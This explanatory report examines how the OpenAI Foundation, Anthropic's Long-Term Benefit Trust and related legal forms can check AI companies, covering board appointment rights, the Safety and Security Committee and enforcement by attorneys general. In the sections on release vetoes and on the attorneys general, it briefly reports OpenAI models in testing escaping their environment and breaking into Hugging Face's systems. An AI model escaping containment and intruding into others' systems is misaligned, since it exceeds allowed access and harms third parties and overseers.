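# Can a foundation that owns or controls an AI company restrain it?

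## What is an equity-holding foundation, and what would count as a real check?

An equity-holding foundation is a nonprofit that owns shares in a company. If the shares carry enough votes, the foundation also chooses the company's directors. Such foundations have controlled European breweries, drug makers and other businesses for more than a century. In artificial intelligence (AI), the leading example is the OpenAI Foundation. It appoints the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and held 26% of the company when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a trust that elects most of its directors but has no shareholding or claim on its profits.

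Both arrangements respond to a problem with raising money. Building advanced AI costs far more than founders and donors can supply. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for its 2026 stock-market listing disclosed $417 billion in future leases of computing power and infrastructure. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales that November. OpenAI also cited the need to raise capital as a reason for its restructuring. Investors who supply that much usually receive votes as well as a share of the profits, and founders who think AI is dangerous have reason to worry about how investors will use those votes. A safety test that delays a launch by three months costs the investors money, while much of the benefit goes to people who own no shares.

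When Anthropic introduced its trust, it described how this pressure reaches a board. Directors are pushed towards stockholders' financial interests because stockholders elect them and may remove them, only stockholders can sue them, and companies often pay them in shares. Customers and suppliers can bargain over prices and terms, but the general public has no contract with the company and cannot charge it for the risks it creates, which economists call externalities. Anthropic added that safety and commercial success seldom conflict in day-to-day decisions, and that it expected the trust to deal mainly with long-range issues and extreme events. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, see a deeper conflict. They argue that it is built into the design, because OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from investors and then let self-appointed "guardians" decide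 how much profit to give up for the mission. On either account, the arrangement matters most when safety would cost investors a great deal.

### The legal forms

A founder who wants to limit investors' influence can choose among several legal forms, and AI companies combine them.

A nonprofit may earn profits but may not pay them out to the people who control it. It becomes a nonprofit parent when it owns a for-profit subsidiary and has decisive influence over it, usually through a majority of the votes or the power to appoint the board. OpenAI, founded as a nonprofit in 2015, became a nonprofit parent in 2019 when it created a for-profit subsidiary to pay for its research. Eldar and Ørberg, in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, distinguish two reasons for wanting such control. Some nonprofits run a business for the income, which they give to charity. Others control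 a business so that the business itself serves the mission, as when a fair-trade firm buys from poor farmers. Nonprofits of the second kind are more likely to disagree with the other investors, because they want the business to behave differently. Eldar and Ørberg class OpenAI before its 2025 restructuring as mission-driven and read the restructuring as an apparent shift towards income.

In continental Europe, nonprofit control of a company usually takes the form of an enterprise foundation, also called an industrial foundation. Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg both have such owners. *What is Enterprise Foundations?*, a guide from the Center for Corporate Governance at Copenhagen Business School, gives the defining features. A founder irrevocably donates a controlling stake to a foundation that has no owners or members. A charter fixes the foundation's purpose, and a public authority checks that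 the foundation obeys the charter and the law, but it cannot overrule a bad business decision. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) adds that the foundation's directors generally choose their own successors and receive fixed pay, with no bonus for the company's success.

American examples are rare because a 1969 tax law penalises private foundations (roughly, those funded by a single donor or a small group) for holding more than 20% of a company. Other kinds of nonprofit face few such limits, which Eldar and Ørberg give as one reason nonprofit control is spreading in the United States.

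A purpose trust has a stated aim instead of beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for named beneficiaries, who can take them to court. Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, has allowed perpetual purpose trusts since 2008, even for aims that are not charitable. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is one. Its outside lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees must use their powers to make the company combine profit with the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Because there are no beneficiaries to hold the trustees to that aim, the trust agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of its larger, longer-standing stockholders.

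OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company with ordinary stockholders, but the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. PBC status by itself does not place another body above the board.

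The people this duty is supposed to protect cannot enforce it, because directors of a PBC owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. If a company releases a model that helps criminals empty bank accounts, the victims may have other legal claims, but they cannot sue the directors for giving their interests too little weight. Only stockholders can bring that case, and theirs are the profits that directors are supposed to weigh against everyone else's interests. To sue, they must hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion, a 2% stake in the unlisted company was worth $10 billion. Anthropic's listing made its threshold far lower. At the closing price of $88.91 on November 20, 2026, about 22,500 shares would have met it.

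A stockholder who does sue will probably lose. Directors satisfy their duties in a balancing decision if they are informed and disinterested and if a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve the decision. Fried and Reiter point out that Delaware law doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get. A board could give profit a third of the weight or a fifth, and the courts have offered no guidance. By the same reasoning, a board could give it nine-tenths. Directors must report to stockholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but they need not publish the report unless the company's own rules require it.

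The PBC form therefore protects a board that puts safety ahead of profit but does very little to constrain one that doesn't. Anthropic gave much the same reason for adding a trust, saying that PBC status let directors legally weigh the public interest but did not make them accountable to the public.

### Votes and money

A share normally combines control rights, which let the holder make decisions or choose who makes them, with cash-flow rights, which entitle the holder to part of the profits and of the company's value. A company can separate the two by issuing more than one class of share.

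An invented company, Tern, has 200 Class A shares with ten votes each and 800 Class B shares with one vote each. Every share receives the same dividend. A foundation owns all of Class A, and outside investors own all of Class B. The foundation has 2,000 of the 2,800 votes, or 71%, so under ordinary majority voting it can choose the whole board. It receives only 20% of the profits. If it makes Tern postpone a product and the delay costs $50 million in profit, the foundation bears $10 million of the loss and the investors $40 million.

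Suppose that Class A shares pay no dividend. The foundation still has 71% of the votes, and the delay costs it nothing. Or suppose that the original terms hold, but the foundation and the investors swap shares. The foundation then collects 80% of the profits but has 29% of the votes, so it cannot order the delay.

Share classes of this sort are common. Of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 41% had more than one share class (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Founders usually hold the stronger votes, and companies much less often give them to a body with a mission. Patagonia, the clothing company, did so in 2022 and almost completely separated voting rights from rights to profits. The Washington Times (2022) reported that its founder transferred the voting stock, 2% of the total, to a purpose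 trust and the non-voting 98% to an organisation that spends the profits on environmental causes.

The table below sorts several bodies by the rights they hold.

| | Has cash-flow rights | Has no cash-flow rights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has control rights | OpenAI Foundation, Novo Nordisk Foundation, Hershey Trust, Mozilla Foundation | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Has no control rights | An ordinary endowment; Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | An advisory board |

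According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation can replace OpenAI's directors at any time. Besides its 26% stake, it also received a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the share price rises far enough. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of the directors of Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker. The Hershey Trust has about 80% of the votes in Hershey, the American chocolate company, and uses the income to support a school. The Mozilla Foundation controls the company that makes the Firefox browser, and that company has no outside investors.

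Anthropic appears in the table twice. Its trust holds a single share that elects a majority of the board but carries no economic rights. The company also placed about 5% of its stock in a Public Benefit Fund, in shares with almost no votes. An ordinary endowment, such as a university's, also usually has too few votes in any one company to matter, because it spreads its money over many. Advisory board members may know the company well, but they can't make it follow their advice.

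Bodies in the same cell can have very different aims, so their legal rights alone do not settle whether they will restrain their companies. Fried and Reiter argue that the Hershey and Novo Nordisk owners need steady cash for their causes, which keeps their aims close to those of other investors. The OpenAI Foundation's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, benefits all of humanity. Pursuing that mission faithfully may mean giving up profitable projects.

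### Four requirements

A check is a body that can stop or change a company's decision against the wishes of its managers or investors, and would do so when its mission requires. It needs power (a legal right to act), information (knowing when to act), motive (wanting to act) and endurance (surviving the reaction, so that its decision stands). Strength in one does not make up for the lack of another.

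Suppose a foundation appoints the board of an AI company, and the company plans to release a new model in two weeks. Internal tests suggest the model could help an amateur break into the control systems of water plants. The engineers think they can fix this in three months, but a rival will launch a similar model within a month. The foundation's mission clearly calls for a delay.

If the foundation lacks power, it can object to a release, but the chief executive can go ahead anyway. The power to appoint directors can be too slow if the release is two weeks away, because the foundation must first replace the board, and the new board must then overrule the managers. A direct right to halt a release avoids this delay. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, reported that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation, has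 that right. Stokel-Walker found it less clear from Anthropic's prospectus who has the final say over releasing a dangerous model.

If the foundation has a veto but only the engineers have the test results, its directors will learn about the water plants after the launch, perhaps from a newspaper. A right to request documents helps only if somebody knows what to ask for and can understand the answer. Anthropic's trustees may request whatever is reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, though Morley and colleagues noted that the company may withhold some information, for instance to protect customers' confidentiality. Weiss (2026) doubts that access would be enough, because mission-minded outsiders often lack the expertise or leverage to counterbalance founders and investors.

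Directors can lack the motive to restrain a company without acting in bad faith. This time the foundation's directors have both the veto and the test results. They also expect that if the rival launches first, the company's shares will fall, leaving the foundation less money for the medical research it hopes to fund. Several also sit on the company's board and have spent a year preparing the launch. They decide that the tests are inconclusive. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". A body that owns no shares doesn't have this financial incentive, but its members may still trust the managers too readily or dislike conflict.

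Even if the directors order the delay and mean it, the order may not last. Investors could suspend the next round of funding, and senior engineers could threaten to join the rival. The company may collapse within a week, and the foundation would then have no say over the model or the people who built it. Under that pressure, the directors may withdraw the order, or resign and be replaced by directors who withdraw it. OpenAI's board lost a similar contest in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He was back four days later, and most of the directors behind the dismissal left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to safety concerns. A decision can also fail to last for legal reasons. Under the rules Anthropic announced with its trust, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees'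 consent.

Outsiders can check a foundation's power more easily than its motive or endurance, because much of that power is written in charters and agreements. Motive and endurance become visible only in a conflict, and most conflicts inside companies stay private. If a foundation has never halted a release, outsiders can't tell whether its directors are passive or its managers may have learned to propose only releases that the directors will accept.

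## What powers does the OpenAI Foundation hold over OpenAI?

OpenAI began as a nonprofit corporation without shares, so nobody could own it. Its founders filed OpenAI's *Certificate of Incorporation* (2015) in Delaware on December 8, 2015. In 2019 the nonprofit added a for-profit subsidiary, which it managed, and the nonprofit's mission came ahead of profit in every decision. Investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, and any profit above that cap would go to the nonprofit.

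In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end this control. Under the plan, a PBC would run the business and the nonprofit would fund charitable work in health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and in May 2025 it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. The restructuring took effect on October 28, 2025. Ordinary stock replaced the capped shares, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a PBC with the same mission.

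The Foundation's powers now rest on the company's certificate of incorporation (its corporate charter) and on the restructuring agreements. The fullest public list of terms is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed the day before the restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises that state's conditions, which are largely the same. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers, AI policy advocates and a former OpenAI employee, counts 20 concessions across the two agreements in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). It opposed the conversion but judged the final terms much better than OpenAI's first proposal.

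### Choosing and removing directors

The Foundation holds the company's Class N stock, and only the holder of that stock can appoint the company's directors. This right does not depend on owning ordinary shares, so the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still choose the board. It would lose the right if it gave up the Class N stock, a decision the memorandum leaves to the Foundation's own directors.

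The Foundation can also remove the company's directors, but it shares this power with the shareholders. The California memorandum applies "sole" only to the power to appoint directors, although Transformer reported that the Foundation alone could both appoint and remove them. Not For Private Gain reads the company's charter as allowing a two-thirds vote of the shareholders to dismiss a director, but preventing shareholders other than the Foundation from removing more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

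The Foundation's ordinary shares count in that vote, which makes a dismissal hard to pass. If every share has one vote and the Foundation opposes the dismissal with 26%, the other shareholders need about 90% of the remaining votes. Microsoft, which held roughly 27% of the company at the restructuring, could defeat the proposal by siding with the Foundation. The Foundation's ability to block a dismissal weakens as the company issues new shares to others. If its stake fell to 15%, the other shareholders would need only about 78% of the remaining votes.

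Even if investors won a vote to dismiss a director, the Foundation would choose the replacement. On a board of nine, investors could dismiss three directors in a year. The threat of dismissal might still influence a director, and Not For Private Gain raises the concern that shareholders would use it against those who seem too devoted to the mission.

Fried and Reiter nevertheless describe OpenAI's guardians as "fully insulated", because investors cannot take away their power. That is true of the Foundation's directors, who choose their own successors and whom the company's shareholders cannot dismiss. It is less true of the company's directors, but the difference has limited practical effect because, going by OpenAI's announcements up to late 2026, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

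The Foundation has no direct right to dismiss the chief executive, who answers to the company's board. Under bylaws that the company adopted in October 2025, dismissal requires a two-thirds vote of the directors who are not employees. The old rule required a simple majority of the nonprofit's board. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) takes this from an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. With eight such directors on the company's board, dismissal would need six votes, and three directors could block it. The Foundation could replace those three, but it would be doing so during a dispute about the chief executive.

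### Consent and notice

As long as the Foundation holds the Class N stock, the company needs its written approval to:

- amend the company's corporate governance guidelines;
- change the article of its charter that states the mission;
- agree to a sale of the company, a similar transaction or a sale of material assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create or issue other shares that can vote in elections of directors, with some exceptions for a class of common stock called Class B;
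- change the charter or bylaws in a way that does disproportionate harm to the rights of the Class N holder.

These rights keep the company under the Foundation's control but give the Foundation little say over how the company operates. They do not cover product launches, budgets, military contracts, lobbying or the choice of chief executive. Before the restructuring, the nonprofit could intervene in all of these because it managed the business. It now has to act through the directors it appoints, except on safety and security.

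The nonprofit also gave up a special claim over artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI had promised that the nonprofit would govern AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property excluded it, so the nonprofit could have decided to keep an AGI system off the market. Microsoft's access now runs through 2032 and covers AGI, and the Foundation has no separate right to govern AGI.

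The Foundation must also notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a charter amendment that materially reduces the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice is valid only if it includes all the material facts. The attorney general may hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense. Delaware is also entitled to advance notice of significant changes in governance.

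The notice period gives an attorney general time to object or go to court, but the memorandum does not give the office a veto. The duty to give notice arises when the Foundation is about to consent to something the company wants. The list does not name a decision by the Foundation to surrender its Class N stock, although the state could argue that surrender amounts to a change of control.

Other terms require a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who meets that standard. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior company managers must be available every quarter. Directors of both the Foundation and the company must attend annual training on their separate duties to each.

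### The mission-only clause

Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation balance profit against other interests. In a May 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain warned that OpenAI's directors would do the same unless the company's charter changed that default. The final charter changes it only for safety and security issues. On those issues, directors must consider only the mission, and may not consider the financial interests of stockholders "or any other interest".

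The clause bars directors from deciding for certain reasons, but it does not determine what they decide. Suppose a delay would cost OpenAI $2 billion. A director who votes against the delay to save investors the money breaks the rule. Another director may argue that the delay would let a more reckless rival take the lead, which would be worse for humanity. The clause allows that argument because it is about the mission. A director whose real concern was the $2 billion could make the same argument, and an outsider would have trouble proving that money was the real reason.

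OpenAI's principles limit this argument somewhat. The restructuring agreements require the company to follow the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from its corporate charter. In the OpenAI Charter, the company promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A director who takes this promise seriously cannot easily treat every rival's progress as a reason to hurry. However, the promise is not in the corporate charter, and Not For Private Gain argues that it would have to be there to legally bind the company.

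The mission-only rule applies only to "safety and security issues", a term the agreements never fully define. The California memorandum refers to issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise" and includes everything that members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) do or decide in that role, as well as the company board's decisions on such matters. This wording helps if the SSC has already taken up a question, but it is circular when the disagreement is about whether the SSC should have the question.

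Whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is clearly a safety issue, and the price of a subscription normally isn't. A harder case would arise if managers wanted to loosen the limits on romantic conversations because users kept leaving for a rival's chatbot, but psychologists on the staff thought the change would harm some lonely users. The directors would have to ignore the lost subscriptions if this were a safety issue, but could weigh them against the harm if it were an ordinary product decision. The memorandum separately commits OpenAI to reducing risks to "teens and others", but it does not settle which rule the directors must follow here.

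The mission-only rule does not explicitly cover lobbying decisions, such as opposing a safety law because compliance would be expensive. Not For Private Gain called this omission regrettable. A later review, Not For Private Gain (2026), noted that OpenAI had still not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security".

### The Safety and Security Committee

The SSC began with much less authority than it has now. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee, it could only make recommendations to the full board, and its members included Altman, the chief executive. The nonprofit's board set out the committee's powers in a written consent dated September 15, 2024. By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) was telling governments that the SSC oversaw major model releases and could delay one "until safety concerns are resolved".

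The restructuring agreements keep the committee within the Foundation and preserve its authority. It oversees the company's safety and security practices in developing and deploying models. The company and the Foundation must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. The committee can also require safeguards, including halting a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.

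The agreements are less clear about what the SSC can stop before a release. The power to halt explicitly covers "the release of models or AI systems". The approval right extends further, to the company's practices in developing models, so the SSC could reasonably claim that it can stop a training run or a dangerous test. But the public documents do not expressly grant that power. This gap matters because a model can do harm before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was still testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

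The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and may not be a director of the company. The other members may serve on both boards. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, has been chair since before the restructuring. Later in 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, who had worked on evaluating frontier AI models for the US government. He joined the committee and, like Kolter, is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

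Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives the information the company regularly gives its directors, and anything else it gives them about safety and security. This keeps him informed about what reaches the board, but if engineers notice a problem and their managers do not report it upwards, he will not learn about it from the board papers.

The company must also provide the Foundation, free of charge, with the staff, technology and research access it reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could use this right to have company engineers repeat a test for the SSC, or to get access to a model before launch. This is one of the Foundation's stronger rights because, according to the memorandum, the company cannot end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent.

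Several of the documents that define these powers remain private. The table shows the position that Not For Private Gain described in September 2026.

| Document | What it covers | Public? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company's certificate of incorporation | Class N rights and the mission-only clause | Yes |
| The restructuring agreements | The conditions set by California and Delaware | Yes |
| The written consent of September 15, 2024 | The SSC's authorities | No |
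| The contract between the company and the Foundation | The SSC's approval right | No |
| The support and services agreement | The staff, technology and help owed to the Foundation | No |

California's attorney general is entitled to a copy of the contract that covers the approval right and of any material amendment, so the state can check terms that the public cannot see.

### A disputed release

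Suppose the company with the water-plant model is OpenAI, and its tests give conflicting results about whether an amateur could use the model to break into a plant.

Company staff make the first judgment under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for testing models for dangerous abilities and deciding which safeguards they need. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the model has crossed a risk threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. In this example, the group finds that the model falls just below the threshold.

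The decision then goes to Altman. Under the April 2025 version of the framework, the advisory group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final management decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Altman approves the launch. He is also a director, so the mission-only clause applies to him when the board deals with a safety issue. It is less clear whether the clause applies when he acts only as chief executive, because it refers to the company's board and the members of the SSC.

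The SSC reviews the test results and tells the company to hold the launch until engineers have fixed the problem. It can halt a release that the threshold would allow, so it does not have to show that the advisory group misapplied the threshold. Altman's approval does not override the SSC's instruction, and no published provision lets the company's board overrule it. If the board discusses the matter, its members are allowed to consider only the mission.

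The SSC's authority is easier to establish from public documents than its procedure. The memorandum describes both an approval right and a power to halt, which have different effects if the committee does nothing. A launch that needs approval waits until the SSC agrees, while one that the SSC can only halt goes ahead unless the committee acts in time. The contract that should reconcile the two powers is private. The public documents also don't specify how many members must agree, how long the committee has to decide, or who decides that the safety concerns have been resolved. OpenAI's 2025 description covered "major" releases, so managers and the committee could also disagree about whether an updated version of an existing model needs review.

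If the managers launched anyway, the company would be ignoring an authority it had promised two attorneys general it would respect, and probably breaking its contract with the Foundation. The Foundation could replace the company's directors and have the new board withdraw the model. It could presumably also sue for breach of contract, and an attorney general might intervene. Each of these steps could take longer than the launch.

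The Foundation's board could also get around the objection less visibly. The SSC is a committee of that board, which defined the committee's authority and could presumably change it. The Foundation would have to notify California's attorney general before making any material change to that authority, but the memorandum sets no specific notice period. Replacing some of the committee's members might not count as such a change. Since most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, those who favour the launch may have the votes to appoint members more likely to allow it. The consent rights do not prevent this, because they protect the Foundation from the company, not from its own directors.

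OpenAI's internal rules add to the uncertainty. The April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows "the Board" to reverse a management decision, but it dates from when OpenAI had a single board. Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026 that the document still did not mention the split into two organisations or the SSC's power to stop a release. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is mainly meant to meet Californian and European rules, and OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework alongside it.

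OpenAI is rewriting its safety framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the planned revision the same day. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before its release. These reviews give the company more chances to stop a model. They would strengthen the Foundation's position if the new rules also stated when the SSC must see the results and whether a model must wait for the SSC's approval.

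### Would the powers survive a stock-market listing?

On June 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement (S-1) to the US securities regulator, a formal step towards selling shares to the public. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that the company had not decided on the timing. In July, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, said a debut in 2027 was possible. As of early December 2026, OpenAI was not publicly known to have published the S-1 or amended the parts of its charter that protect the Foundation. Not For Private Gain had found no charter amendments of any kind up to September.

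The Foundation keeps its appointment and consent rights for as long as it holds the Class N stock, and nothing in the California memorandum ends them if OpenAI goes public. The memorandum has no expiry date, and only a written agreement between OpenAI and the attorney general can terminate it. If OpenAI listed its shares and changed nothing else, the Foundation would still choose OpenAI's board.

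Before a listing, a company normally converts its investors' preferred shares into common stock and adopts a new charter written for public shareholders. *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* reports that OpenAI's charter authorised about 5.5 billion preferred shares, so a rewrite is likely. Bankers might then ask for weaker Class N rights, arguing that public investors would pay more for shares in a company they could influence. Any material weakening would need the Foundation's written consent, which makes the rights hard for investors to take away, but the Foundation's directors could agree to give them up after giving California 21 days' notice.

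A listing would also affect the shareholders' power to remove directors. New shares would reduce the Foundation's percentage of the vote unless it bought some of them. But thousands of scattered shareholders may find it harder to form a two-thirds majority than a few large investors would.

The SSC's approval right is harder to assess because it depends partly on the private contract. The memorandum requires such a contract and requires the company to send California any material amendment promptly, but it does not expressly require the attorney general to approve amendments. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on the mission that both the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights will remain in force after a listing.

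## Who can make a foundation do its duty?

The OpenAI Foundation's directors could give up the Class N stock, or keep it and never object to anything the company does. Investors cannot dismiss them for either choice. Fried and Reiter call guardians in this position "agents without principals". Charity law imposes duties on the directors, but it gives very few people the right to sue to enforce them.

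American lawyers usually say that a charity's directors have three duties. The duty of care requires them to gather the relevant facts and consider them before deciding. The duty of loyalty requires them to act for the charity's purpose, not for their own benefit or another organisation's. The duty of obedience requires them to follow the charity's governing documents, above all the purpose stated there, though some courts treat this as part of loyalty. Trustees owe similar duties, but courts have traditionally been stricter with them about conflicts of interest.

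Suppose OpenAI is about to list its shares, and the Foundation's directors agree to surrender the Class N stock because bankers expect this to raise the share price. A director who voted without reading the terms would breach the duty of care, and one who held OpenAI shares and voted to enrich herself would breach the duty of loyalty. A critic could accuse the whole board of disobeying the Foundation's purpose, because controlling OpenAI is the Foundation's most direct means of making sure AGI benefits humanity. The directors would reply that a richer Foundation could do more good in other ways.

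A court might never decide who was right, because courts generally defer to charity directors who are informed and have no conflict of interest, much as they defer to company directors. OpenAI's mission is also broad enough that directors could honestly make many different decisions under it. Directors face far more legal risk for taking a bribe than for approving every launch.

Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so they are on both sides when the company asks for the Foundation's consent. This weakens the case for deferring to their decisions, because courts look harder at decisions made by people with divided loyalties. But courts can do this only after someone with the right to sue has brought a case.

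In an ordinary company, a shareholder can sue to make the directors do their duty. A charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries may be impossible to list, as with OpenAI, whose beneficiaries are all of humanity. If each of them could sue, the directors might spend most of their time in court, so the law traditionally left enforcement to the state attorney general.

The California Supreme Court loosened this rule in *Holt* (1964), which allowed some trustees of a medical college to sue the others. By the same reasoning, a dissenting director of the OpenAI Foundation could probably sue her colleagues. She would know more than any outsider about what had gone wrong, but she would be suing the people who decide whether she keeps her seat.

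### The attorneys general

Delaware and California both supervise the OpenAI Foundation, Delaware because the nonprofit incorporated there and California because its headquarters and assets are there. Either state's attorney general can demand records and go to court. A judge can then block or undo a transaction, make directors repay the charity's losses, or remove them.

Neither attorney general had to sue in 2025. A lawsuit could have delayed the restructuring for years while OpenAI was trying to raise money, and the prospect of one was enough to keep the nonprofit in control and secure the other terms of the restructuring agreements. The attorneys general lost much of this bargaining power when the deal closed. To change the structure now, they would have to persuade a judge that OpenAI had broken the law or its promises.

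Jesse Fried says in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) that if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to list on the stock market at a good price, the company may ask the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement. They could refuse, but terms that two officials negotiated are easier to relax than a statute because no legislature has to vote.

Some of the terms are easy to enforce. OpenAI had a year from the restructuring to find a second Foundation director who was not also on the company's board. Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that it had not done so after ten months. Paul Christiano's appointment that September met the requirement about a month before the deadline. Anyone could check this from the dates and the lists of directors. Checking whether the company's directors considered only the mission when they discussed a dangerous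 model would require minutes, emails and probably sworn testimony.

The attorneys general also depend heavily on OpenAI for information. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. The attorneys general cannot learn about a problem from their regular meetings with OpenAI's managers if the managers have not noticed it. Outsiders who might alert the states have even less information. Ellen Aprill, the nonprofit tax scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well a company is governed when it has to publish so little.

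Staffing also limits enforcement. State charity lawyers also deal with sham fundraisers, hospital sales and embezzling treasurers, and California's office supervises more than 100,000 registered charities. Few of these lawyers have probably ever judged whether a test of an AI model was adequate. California can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, which helps, but only for proposals that require advance notice, such as a change of control, and not for the company's everyday safety decisions.

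Both attorneys general are elected, and both states benefit from OpenAI's business. OpenAI has its headquarters in California, and Delaware earns a large share of its state revenue from companies that incorporate there. An election can also make an attorney general more willing to act, though not always for the charity's sake. In 2002 Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, persuaded a court to block the Hershey Trust from selling the Hershey company, a sale many local people opposed.

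California can also act against OpenAI directly, without going through the Foundation. If the company breaks the commitments in its Frontier Governance Framework, it risks penalties under SB 53, the state's AI safety law, and the state need not show that any charity director did wrong. Not For Private Gain describes that framework as a weaker version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so the state may not be able to enforce some of the company's more demanding promises this way.

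### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a rival, tried to enforce the nonprofit's purpose himself. He gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020 and left its board in 2018. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, in a federal court in California. He later added Microsoft, accusing it of helping them. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers described the dispute in a January 15, 2026 order, available on FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

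Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. In California, a gift can create such a trust if the donor intends it to and gives the property for a charitable purpose. For example, a gift to a hospital for medical research can create a trust that requires the hospital to spend the money on research, but a gift for the hospital's general purposes does not create one.

Musk said he had donated on the condition that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and share its technology publicly as open source. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into it. Steven Molo, one of Musk's lawyers, compared this to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos, the Daily Journal reported. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations.

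Musk also claimed unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants had kept benefits that were not rightly theirs. He had accused them of fraud as well, but dropped those claims days before the trial, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. He sought about $134 billion and an order blocking OpenAI's conversion.

Musk first had to show that he had standing, the legal right to bring the case. One route was to become a relator, a private person whom the attorney general authorises to sue on the public's behalf. In April 2025, California's attorney general refused to give that status to Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, according to OpenAI's court filing *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Musk therefore needed standing of his own, as a donor.

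Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 the judge declined to stop the restructuring before trial, but indicated that she would be inclined to block OpenAI's move away from nonprofit control if Musk's gifts had created a trust. Without a trust, he would have no standing to object.

OpenAI argued that a donor cannot enforce a charitable trust. The 1959 edition of the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of the law by legal scholars, supports that view, but the 2012 edition allows such suits. Gonzalez Rogers followed the later edition and also relied on a 2005 case in which a California court let a donor sue over a UCLA professorship, because the university had accepted the money and then failed to appoint a qualified person.

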